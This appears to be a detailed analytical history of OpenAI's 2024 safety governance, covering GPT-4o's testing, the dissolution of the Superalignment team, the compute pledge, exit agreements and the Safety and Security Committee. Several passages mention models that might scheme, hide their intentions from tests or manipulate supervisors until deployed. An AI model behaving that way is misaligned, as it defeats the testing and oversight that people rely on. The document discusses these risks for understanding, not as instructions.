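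OpenAI reported no independent audit in the GPT-4o system card, and it is unclear whether one took place. Under the beta framework, auditors would check OpenAI's own findings or methods, but METR and Apollo ran their own tests. Those tests added evidence about autonomy and scheming but did not check OpenAI's ratings for persuasion or biology. Gryphon Scientific helped design the biology test, so it could not have audited that test independently. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that an internal team had created the preparedness evaluations.

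The Washington Post wrote that the framework called for outside auditors if the risks were high enough, so a medium-risk model would not have needed an audit. The audit clause contains no such condition, although both worked examples in the beta version of the framework involve higher risks. But the Safety Advisory Group sets the audit schedule, so OpenAI had not missed an audit if the group had not yet called for one.

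OpenAI kept its promise to give outside researchers access for testing, which went to the red teamers, METR and Apollo. It had promised governments the same access, but the card does not describe any government testing of GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI kept that promise. They also cannot judge the last steps in the decision process, because the card covers the advisory group's recommendation but not Leadership's decision, and OpenAI did not disclose whether the directors received the test results before the launch.

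Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Washington Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their own policies. The card addressed part of that complaint by giving outsiders results to examine, but they still had to rely on OpenAI to tell them whether it had followed its procedures. Similar disputes have continued under later versions of the framework. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that the framework required, and OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. Experts raised doubts about the same safeguards in July, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), this time over OpenAI's large-scale use of models inside the company.

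## The end of the Superalignment team, May 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced within hours of each other on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI, which launched GPT-4o that same week. They had led the Superalignment team since OpenAI set it up ten months earlier. By Friday, OpenAI had confirmed that the team no longer existed as a separate unit.

### The departures

Several safety staff had left before them. William Saunders resigned in February and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, in April. Kokotajlo said he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) also lists Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) reports that Cullen O'Keefe, also on the governance team, quit around the same time. Aschenbrenner did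 not choose to leave, so his exit is weaker evidence of what safety staff thought of the company.

Sutskever had been absent for months. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November and then changed sides, and according to some press reports he led the team remotely after that. Kahn's sources denied this in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). They said he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, had no access to the team's research and played no part in directing it. If they were right, Leike had run the team alone since late November.

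Sutskever left on good terms, at least in public. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He praised Altman, Brockman and Murati, as well as Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist. He said he was moving to a project that mattered to him personally. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says his departure followed disagreements with Altman over the pace of AI development.

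Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". Kahn dates his resignation to Friday 17 May, the day Leike explained why he had left, but Hetzner had already quoted the post on 15 May.

### Leike's criticism and the reply

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking ...". Most of the press quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) also reported his view that OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI.

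His complaint about resources was more specific. He wrote that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power its research needed. Colleagues could confirm or deny this more easily than a claim that the culture had slipped.

Altman replied the same day, saying Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). On Saturday Brockman posted a longer reply, signed "Sam and Greg", in which the two men thanked Leike and said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They called for a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024) objected that Altman and Brockman gave few specifics about how OpenAI prioritised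 safety in developing its current models.

Kahn took the reply to mean that OpenAI would put much more effort into testing the models it was developing than into theories about how to make later ones safe. If so, Altman and Brockman were defending the change of priorities that Leike had protested against, since his team focused on systems that did not yet exist. But this contrast between testing and theory is too sharp, because the Superalignment team also tried to learn from existing models. In December 2023 it had published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The reply, as Kahn and Axios reported it, did not address Leike's complaint about computing power.

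### What became of the staff and their work

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported on 17 May that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the team. The company described this instead as integrating the group more deeply across its research. Axios reported the company's claim that the change had begun "weeks ago".

If OpenAI started breaking up the team before its leaders resigned, their departure cannot have been the original reason. Leike might have resigned partly because he was losing his team. However, Kahn reported that only after Leike resigned did the company tell the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI moved some of the work in April and the rest in May. The earlier date comes only from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the dissolution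 as planned.

John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, became the scientific lead for alignment work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists him among those who had left by late August, so OpenAI's alignment research lost two leaders in a little over three months.

Goldman's list also includes the researchers Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo, a critic who had left in April, told her that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up". He was counting staff across the company, so his figures do not show how many of the Superalignment team's 25 members stayed. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in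 its scientific approach to risk, but did not offer a different count.

Kokotajlo also partly supported OpenAI's account of the reorganisation, saying that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The research therefore did not stop on 17 May, though fewer people may have been doing it by August.

The argument for moving the researchers into other teams was reasonable. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety staff, and that all three companies preferred to have the work done throughout the organisation rather than in a separate team. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure. The critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

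OpenAI's experience suggests drawbacks both to having a separate safety team and to spreading safety researchers across other teams. Superalignment had a name, two prominent leaders and a public pledge of computing power, but by its staff's account it still lost the arguments over resources, so separate status was evidently not enough. Once its researchers were spread across other teams, no leader had the main job of making those arguments, and outsiders had no single group whose budget they could ask about. OpenAI has since done much the same with its mission alignment team, which it created in 2024, after Superalignment ended, to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader "chief futurist".

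### Did OpenAI stop taking the danger seriously?

Salib, a law professor, argued that OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety. He reasoned that the company was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about dangerous AI to work, because it had the most advanced models to study and immense resources. People who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned that support. He considered the possibility that the work had become obsolete and its leaders were clinging to their positions, but rejected it because Sutskever and Leike were both talented enough to move to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

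The argument is stronger for Leike than for Sutskever. Leike said publicly that he was leaving over priorities and resources. Sutskever had helped dismiss the chief executive, who then returned, and that would make it hard to stay at any company, whatever its attitude to safety. Salib also moves quickly from the claim that these researchers could not do their work at OpenAI to the claim that the company no longer takes catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI could have decided that the Preparedness team's tests of current models were a better use of its chips than research on hypothetical models. Salib anticipated a similar objection and answered that, even if views inside OpenAI had sincerely changed, ten months was far too soon to drop a team the company had described as protection against an existential threat.

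Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI researcher, blamed the staff. He wrote that people who convince one another of an "impending Great Evil" become increasingly extreme until the organisation marginalises them and they leave. The Decoder, which quoted him, considered a related theory, that OpenAI's managers had cut the team's resources because AGI was not close. It found this hard to reconcile with recent statements by Schulman, who was taking over Leike's role, about how soon AGI might be possible. LeCun worked for a competitor and did not expect AGI soon. His explanation does not address whether OpenAI had kept its promise to the team.

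### The 20% promise

Kahn's half-dozen sources all said that Superalignment never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had pledged over four years. The company budgeted computing power for each team and reassessed the budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

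The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share of compute. The sixth said the team had been short of compute since it was formed that summer. If so, the original shortage cannot have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote in November. The other five accounts can also be explained without punishment, since a team without an influential advocate tends to do badly when budgets are set.

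Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to settle, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source gave Kahn three possible readings. The table shows how much computing each would have required, as a share of what OpenAI's mid-2023 computing power could do in one year. The 14% is what OpenAI would still have had to provide in the final year if the team had received 2% in each of the first three.

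| Reading | Years 1 to 3, each | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| The 20% spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Most of the 20% at the end | 2% | 14% | 20% |

The most generous reading would give the team four times as much compute as the others. If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI had clearly failed to meet it by May 2024, ten months into the four years. On the second reading, the answer depends on whether the team was getting 5%, and Kahn's sources did not give a percentage. On the third, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing so far and still have been on schedule. But that defence depends on a large allocation in the fourth year, and OpenAI dissolved the team during the first year.

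In July 2024, members of the US Senate asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% to what BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as "safety-related research over multiple years". The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced by NDTV).

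Altman introduced this with the words "as we said last july", but the wording had changed. In July 2023, OpenAI had tied the computing power to the alignment of superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could include stopping people from misusing ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have had to pay for anyway. He had some basis for mentioning the entire company, since the original pledge was not only to the Superalignment team. His version would let OpenAI keep its promise without the team. It also made that promise even harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know which work the company counted as safety.

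Saunders (2024) testified before a Senate committee in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He is a named source making much the same claim as Kahn's anonymous ones, but he may have been one of them, and he had left OpenAI three months before the team ended.

### Exit agreements and the silence of former staff

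Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), or both. The fear was reasonable, given what OpenAI asked departing staff to sign.

Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, the same day as the dissolution. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she wrote that the agreement forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

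Altman responded on 18 May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he had not known about it but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said the company was already changing its paperwork and that former employees worried about an old agreement could come to him. In his July letter to the senators, Kwon wrote that OpenAI would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other.

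Even if OpenAI had never used the clause, as Altman said, the threat of losing millions of dollars could keep people quiet. Senator Chuck Grassley raised a more serious concern, writing to OpenAI that its agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to government regulators.

Until OpenAI released people from these terms, outsiders could tell very little from a former employee's silence about that person's opinion of the company. Someone who left without complaint might have been content or might have signed the agreement, and those who had signed could not admit it. Public praise was also hard to interpret. Sutskever's warm farewell may have been sincere, but someone bound by such an agreement could safely have said the same, and it is not publicly known whether he had signed one.

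The restrictions also distort the evidence in the other direction, because the critics who spoke under their own names were willing to risk a great deal of money and may have felt more strongly than the average departing employee. Those who kept quiet did not necessarily all agree with Leike. After the summer of 2024, silence became somewhat more informative, though people who had mutual agreements or hoped to work with OpenAI again still had a reason to say nothing.

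### The framework without the team

OpenAI did not revise the Preparedness Framework when it dissolved the Superalignment team. A copy of the beta that OpenAI was still hosting in late November 2024, six months later, lists the team among those that recommend safeguards and those that contribute to the scorecard. The introduction also says that OpenAI is working to improve its alignment methods, and links to the announcement of the Superalignment team.

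The requirement for "dependable evidence" of alignment at critical pre-mitigation risk survived too.

On a strict reading, OpenAI had breached nothing. Both lists of teams begin with "e.g.", so they are only examples, and the Preparedness team could consult the same researchers in their new positions. The beta commits OpenAI to having one dedicated team, Preparedness, but not to keeping a team for alignment. OpenAI also did not have to produce evidence of alignment in May 2024, because its newest model, GPT-4o, had scored no higher than medium in any category. A company also needs to be able to reorganise its staff without rewriting its safety rules each time, and listing teams as examples allows that.

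The framework arguably lost something important when the Superalignment team ended, because its alignment clause concerns what a model will do unprompted, while the Preparedness team's tests measure what a model can do when somebody tries to draw out a dangerous ability. A model that could hide its intentions might behave perfectly in every test. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would need new approaches for systems able to manipulate their supervisors or "hide misbehavior until deployed", and that finding them had been Superalignment's task. The team's plans to inspect models' internal workings and test its methods on deliberately misaligned models were close to a research programme for producing the evidence the clause requires.

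Such research also takes time. Sutskever and Leike had allowed four years for the core problem, but the forecast in the beta's cybersecurity example gives only six months' warning. If OpenAI waited for a forecast like that before looking for dependable evidence of alignment, it would probably have too little time to invent the methods. It would then have to stop developing the model or accept weaker evidence, which the text does not clearly forbid. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the clause the old framework's only sentence on misalignment and described its vagueness as "very frustrating".

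The strict reading is right about compliance, but it also means that compliance barely depended on whether OpenAI had people able to carry out the framework. OpenAI could lose most of its alignment specialists and still comply fully until a model reached critical risk. Neither Kokotajlo's count nor OpenAI's statements establish how many of the team's researchers continued their work elsewhere in the company, so it is unclear how much of this expertise OpenAI lost.

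Under the beta, any team could have its case for changing the framework included in the Preparedness team's monthly report. OpenAI could have used this process to replace the dissolved team's name or, more usefully, to make someone responsible for the alignment evidence. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI still cited the beta and its limits on development. It attributed its safety work to "safety and alignment research teams", whose tasks included research on AI systems that consistently follow human intent, but did not say which of them would supply the evidence.

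## The Safety and Security Committee, May to September 2024

On 21 May 2024, four days after confirming the end of the Superalignment team, OpenAI published a summary of its safety practices and signed commitments at an international summit in Seoul. A week later its board formed a Safety and Security Committee to review those practices. Altman sat on the committee until September, when OpenAI turned it into an oversight body that did not include him.

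### What OpenAI restated in May

In its update for the summit, OpenAI (2024) listed ten practices, from testing models before release to protecting children and elections. The first practice included a reworded deployment limit. In the beta, OpenAI had written that only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below "can be deployed". In the update, it wrote that it would not release a new model that "crosses a 'Medium' risk threshold" until safeguards brought the score "back to 'Medium'".

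The limit was the same, because a score that has to come back to medium must have been above it, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the week before with a medium rating. Taken alone, the first phrase could also describe a model that has only risen from low to medium.

The new sentence applied only to new models, though, whereas the beta also required OpenAI to stop deploying an existing model that reached high risk until safeguards brought the risk down. It also left out models that OpenAI forecast would reach that level. The update omitted the limit on development entirely. These omissions probably came from summarising, and they did not repeal anything because the beta was still in force. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the next summit, gave both limits in almost exactly the beta's terms.

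The last practice on the list was board oversight. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, company leadership made the final decisions, and the directors oversaw them. It did not mention that the directors could reverse those decisions, a power it had emphasized in December.

OpenAI also announced two changes for its next frontier model. It would allow more time for safety testing before major launches, and it would strengthen its security to ultimately withstand attacks by sophisticated state actors. The testing promise came about a week after the release of GPT-4o, whose final tests had taken one week. The security goal was more specific than the security rule in the beta Preparedness Framework, which does not specify which attackers OpenAI has to keep out.

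### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the following summit, in France. OpenAI had already published one. The signatories also undertook to:

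- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how they had chosen them;
- develop and deploy a model further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds;
- assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to this work;
- explain publicly, with reasons, any change in their approach.

In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds. OpenAI accepted this limit on development on the same day that its update omitted the development limit in its own Preparedness Framework. The Seoul commitments were voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds, so OpenAI did not have to tighten the beta version of its framework to comply.

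Two of the terms were more awkward for OpenAI. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the company had not published the test scores that separated medium risk from high. The promise of sufficient resources came four days after Leike publicly complained that his team had struggled to get computing power.

### The committee's members and task

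OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May. Directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman led it. Five staff members joined them: Madry, who led the Preparedness team; Lilian Weng, who ran Safety Systems; Schulman, who had just taken over alignment research; Matt Knight, the head of security; and Pachocki, the new chief scientist.

OpenAI also planned to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined OpenAI's board and the committee in June.

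The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing OpenAI's processes and safeguards, then make recommendations to the full board. After the board's review, OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. The committee would also continue to advise the board on critical safety and security decisions, but it could not make those decisions or block a release. OpenAI said it had recently begun training its next frontier model.

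The announcement did not mention the Preparedness Framework, although the processes under review presumably included it. OpenAI also did not explain how the committee would work with the Safety Advisory Group. The group advised the company's Leadership on safety decisions, and the committee now advised the board on them.

The Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman and three other directors, reviewed how OpenAI worked. The Superalignment team had done research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The committee could have recommended more alignment research, but it did not replace the researchers. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, was therefore misleading in writing that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge" as the one he had dismantled.

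### A chief executive overseeing himself

Six of the nine original members, Altman and the five staff experts, worked for OpenAI. The other three, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, were outside directors. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) cited a TechCrunch report that described the committee as a who's who of company insiders.

Altman's membership was the most serious problem. Under the beta, the chief executive makes the company's safety decisions unless he designates someone else. As a committee member, Altman would help advise the board on those decisions, and as a director he could then vote on the advice. The committee's four directors were a majority of the seven-member board, so anything all four agreed on had enough votes to pass. Madry and Weng, who were on the committee as staff, had a smaller conflict of interest because they were evaluating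 processes that their own teams ran.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for including staff, because a review of technical safeguards needs people who understand them, and in May none of the outside directors was an AI safety specialist. But Altman could have answered the committee's questions without being a member. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* reports that his place on the committee drew criticism from US senators and former employees.

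On 8 August, OpenAI appointed a director with the missing expertise, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety and ways of testing how robust models are (OpenAI, 2024). He also joined the committee, though NDTV reported at the time that Altman and Taylor were still on it.

### The recommendations of September 2024

The 90 days ended on 26 August. OpenAI published the results three weeks later, after the full board had reviewed them, in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The company said it was adopting the committee's recommendations in five areas:

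1. independent governance of safety and security;
2. stronger security, including tighter divisions between teams' access to information and more staff for round-the-clock monitoring;
3. more openness about its safety work;
4. more collaboration with outside organisations, including on independent testing;
5. a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models.

OpenAI published its own summary instead of the committee's report, and in May it had promised to disclose only the recommendations it adopted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the board rejected or weakened any of the committee's recommendations. The summary's security section, for example, does not repeat the May goal of withstanding sophisticated state attackers.

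Some of the outside collaboration was already under way through OpenAI's recent agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test AI models. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI reported that the two institutes had evaluated its reasoning models o1-preview and o1. This was clearer evidence of government access than the company had given for GPT-4o.

The fifth recommendation could have changed the Preparedness Framework the most. OpenAI planned an "integrated safety and security framework" with clearly defined success criteria for model launches, which the committee would have to approve. Under the beta, Leadership decides on changes to the framework, and the directors can reverse its decisions. If the new framework needed the committee's approval, the directors could block it by withholding that approval. Clear criteria could also have supplied the pass marks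 that OpenAI had not set in December 2023.

But OpenAI did not say whether the integrated framework would replace the Preparedness Framework, absorb it or exist alongside it. In February 2025 the company still called the beta its "current Framework" and expected to publish a revised version later that year.

### The power to delay a release

OpenAI also announced in September that the committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee". Kolter would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff experts were leaving the committee. The table compares the committee's role before and after this change with the board's role under the beta.

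| | Board under the beta | Committee from May 2024 | Committee from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Reverse Leadership's decisions or order a different course | Make recommendations to the full board | With the full board, oversee launches and delay a release until safety concerns are addressed |
| Information | Monthly reports from the Preparedness team and other appropriate documents | A 90-day review of processes and safeguards | Leadership's briefings on major releases, regular technical and monitoring reports, and contact with safety and security staff |
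| Altman's position | Director from March 2024 | Committee member and director | Director only |

The directors had hardly any more authority than before. As a board, they could already reverse a decision to release a model, which includes delaying the release, and order the company to stop training one. OpenAI did not say that the committee could stop training. Unlike the board's power, the committee's stated power could be used only in favor of caution, which was closer to what Mowshowitz had wanted.

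More importantly, particular directors were now responsible for monitoring releases. Under the beta, the whole board received documents and could review decisions, but no director had to examine any particular launch. From September, company leaders were to brief four named directors on the safety evaluations for every major release, and those directors would also receive reports on how models behaved afterwards. OpenAI still did not require their approval, so a launch would go ahead unless someone intervened.

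Leadership's briefings had an obvious weakness, since Toner had accused Altman of misinforming the old board about safety processes. The directors could partly check what they heard through the committee's contact with safety and security staff. They were also still entitled to the Preparedness team's monthly reports under the beta Preparedness Framework.

It is unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself. In September, OpenAI wrote that the committee would, "along with the full board", exercise oversight that included the authority to delay a release. If this meant that the two had to act together, Altman would still have a vote, and the committee's four members would need support from other directors. In February 2025, OpenAI attributed the authority to the committee without mentioning the full board. That supports the reading that the committee could act alone, though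 it comes from one sentence in a general update. OpenAI did not state the committee's voting rules in either document.

As its one example of the committee's work, OpenAI said the members had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations, and that the full board had also reviewed the safety assessment. This was more than it had disclosed about GPT-4o, for which it had not said whether the directors saw the test results. But it did not say whether the directors finished reviewing o1 before its release or asked for any changes. Altman was probably still on the committee during the review, because OpenAI announced the new membership only after releasing the first o1 models.

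None of this required a new version of the framework, because the beta version let the board oversee decisions without specifying how it should divide the work. OpenAI did not add the committee to the framework until it revised the document in April 2025.

### How much the September change fixed

Business Insider's *Sam Altman is leaving a key OpenAI board* (2024) predicted that Altman's departure would satisfy some prominent critics, since only independent directors remained. The change removed the most direct conflict of interest, because the chief executive no longer sat on the committee that examined his decisions and the heads of the safety teams no longer helped to judge their own work. The members were all existing directors but not necessarily Altman's allies, since D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him ten months earlier.

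However, Altman still sat on the full board, and Leadership still appointed the Safety Advisory Group and made the decisions under the beta Preparedness Framework. The committee also lost five technical experts when OpenAI's staff left it, so it relied more on Kolter's judgement and on what the company told it. OpenAI could have had specialists on the committee without this conflict of interest by appointing outside researchers.

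Toner and McCauley had a broader objection that a change of membership could not resolve. They argued that even an independent board could not adequately counter the company's profit incentives. They wanted governments to regulate AI and warned in *The Economist*, as quoted by TIME, that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". Altman had also called for regulation, but OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have required developers to follow safety protocols. More than 30 current and former employees publicly supported the bill.

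The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI for a year before it recapitalized in October 2025, and OpenAI made governance commitments in connection with their reviews. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described the committee as part of the nonprofit's board, still led by Kolter.

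## Aleksander Madry's move from Preparedness, July 2024

About seven weeks into the Safety and Security Committee's 90-day review, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, a member of the committee, from leading the Preparedness team to a research job. The company told its staff but made no public announcement. The move became public on 23 July 2024, when The Information reported it under a headline saying that OpenAI had removed him.

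### Removal or promotion

According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders had told employees the week before that Madry would take a "bigger role within the research organization", doing fundamental work on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps. A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than his old one. In *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, CNBC confirmed with its own sources that the company had removed him from his role and reassigned him to AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety.

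Altman responded on X the same day. Kaur and Biswas of Reuters quoted him as saying that Madry was working on a new and very important research project. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the new role was bigger, which the company had also told its staff. Madry did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

CNBC reported that the decision to move Madry came less than a week before a group of senators sent a letter on Monday 22 July, so OpenAI must have moved him on 16 July at the earliest.

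These accounts differ mainly on whether the move was a promotion. Reasoning clearly mattered to OpenAI, which released its first o1 reasoning models that September, so Madry's new job could have been important without being prominent. Either way, he gave up running Preparedness, the team that rated models before release. Fortune (2025) described safety as a related part of his reasoning job, which is weaker than the "core" safety work OpenAI had mentioned to CNBC.

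The only reason Altman gave for the change was that OpenAI was "unifying our safety work". Disloyalty to Altman is an unlikely explanation, because Madry had resigned when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. On 12 July, days before the move, The Washington Post had published its report on the rushed GPT-4o tests, which Madry's team had run. Neither CNBC nor Reuters connected the report to the move, and the dates alone do not establish a link.

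### Who took over

Altman named two successors, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, the head of Safety Systems. The Information had instead reported that the researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work. Kaur repeated this in the first Reuters story of the day, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, and credited it to a person familiar with the matter. After Altman's post, Reuters rewrote the story around his version as *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, with the note "Changes sourcing, recasts throughout".

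The two accounts are consistent if Candela and Weng were the executives responsible for the team and Patwardhan ran it day to day. This is the most likely interpretation, but it is only partly confirmed. Candela later called himself the former head of preparedness on LinkedIn, while the claim about Patwardhan came from an anonymous source. It is unclear how Candela and Weng divided the job.

Reuters wrote that the two would take over "in the meanwhile", which suggests a temporary arrangement, but the phrase does not appear in the words it quoted from Altman. Madry did not return to the post, and Weng left OpenAI that November.

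### The senators' letter

The day before the news broke, five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. CNBC called them Democrats, but NM Political Report lists one of them, Angus King of Maine, as an independent. OpenAI had already reassigned Madry, so the letter cannot have caused the move. The company might have known the letter was coming, but neither CNBC nor Reuters reported that.

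The move probably did not prompt the US Senate letter either. The letter mentions neither Madry nor the Preparedness Framework, and the latest dated press report it cites is from 13 July, before he changed jobs.

The senators asked twelve questions and wanted answers by 13 August. Besides the 20% computing pledge and the non-disparagement agreements, they asked:

- whether OpenAI would drop any other terms that could punish staff for speaking out, such as a power to keep them out of "tender offers", the organised sales in which employees can turn their equity into cash;
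- how it protected its models from theft;
- whether independent experts could test its systems before release, and whether it planned to give such experts a place in its governance, for example on the Safety and Security Committee;
- whether it would let US government agencies test its next foundation model before deployment;
- how it monitored models after release, and how widespread misuse had to be before the company was very likely to notice.

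The last of these concerned a gap in the beta Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promised to monitor for misuse but did not say how much misuse its monitoring could miss.

OpenAI replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early. In the reply, Jason Kwon said the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to BNN Bloomberg. He also pointed to the committee's review, NDTV reported, although the review still had almost four weeks to run. Asked about tender offers, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. This did not address the question, because former employees can keep their equity and still have no chance to sell it.

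Altman himself posted on 1 August that OpenAI was negotiating an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next foundation model. This fell short of the commitment to government testing that the senators had asked for, but OpenAI did have an agreement with the institute by mid-September. The senators had not asked who ran Preparedness, so OpenAI did not have to explain Madry's move to them.

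### A team with duties and no named head

The beta describes the Preparedness team's duties at length but never mentions a head of the team. It sets no qualifications or notice period for the post, and it does not require OpenAI to tell the board about a change or to fill a vacancy. OpenAI could therefore replace Madry without amending the document.

The more detailed rules for the Safety Advisory Group require Leadership to consult the board on appointments, which OpenAI described as "common for important roles in general". The head of Preparedness surely held an important role, so the directors may well have heard about the change beforehand, although nothing in the beta framework entitled them to advance notice.

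There is a good argument for leaving such things out, since a policy that named its staff would go out of date with every resignation, and a chief executive needs to be able to replace a manager who is doing badly. But the beta had no published pass marks, so it relied heavily on the judgement of the head of the team, who had a strong influence on whether a test result went to the advisory group as medium or high. Madry had led the writing of the framework and the testing of GPT-4o, and he left the team a few weeks before OpenAI published that model's system card. OpenAI could have promised to tell the directors before replacing the head and to let them hear his view of any unfinished evaluations, while still choosing the successor itself.

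### Measuring danger and building safeguards

OpenAI was dividing its safety work seven months before Altman wrote of unifying it. techyes.pages.dev's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays another report by The Information, says the company had given up looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its former head of trust and safety, and replaced his division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. By late July 2024, Superalignment no longer existed and the head of Safety Systems was helping to run Preparedness.

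Altman's post did not explain what else unifying would involve. In September, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Safety and Security Measures with Independent Oversight*, OpenAI was reorganising its research, safety and policy teams to improve collaboration, but that did not settle who would check whose work.

Preparedness's main job was to grade models, including how well their safeguards worked, but Madry told the Senate forum in December 2023 that it also collaborated on mitigations. Safety Systems was one of the teams that recommended safeguards. From July 2024, Weng therefore had authority over people who proposed safeguards and people who graded them. The beta framework allowed this because it has no rule requiring the company's own teams to be independent of each other.

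The argument for keeping them apart is mainly about incentives. People who have spent months on a safeguard want it to work, and a manager responsible for both the safeguard and its test has a reason to accept a borderline pass. A fault in a product people already use will also usually seem more urgent than a danger expected in a year, so a separate team with its own head can protect the slower work from being neglected.

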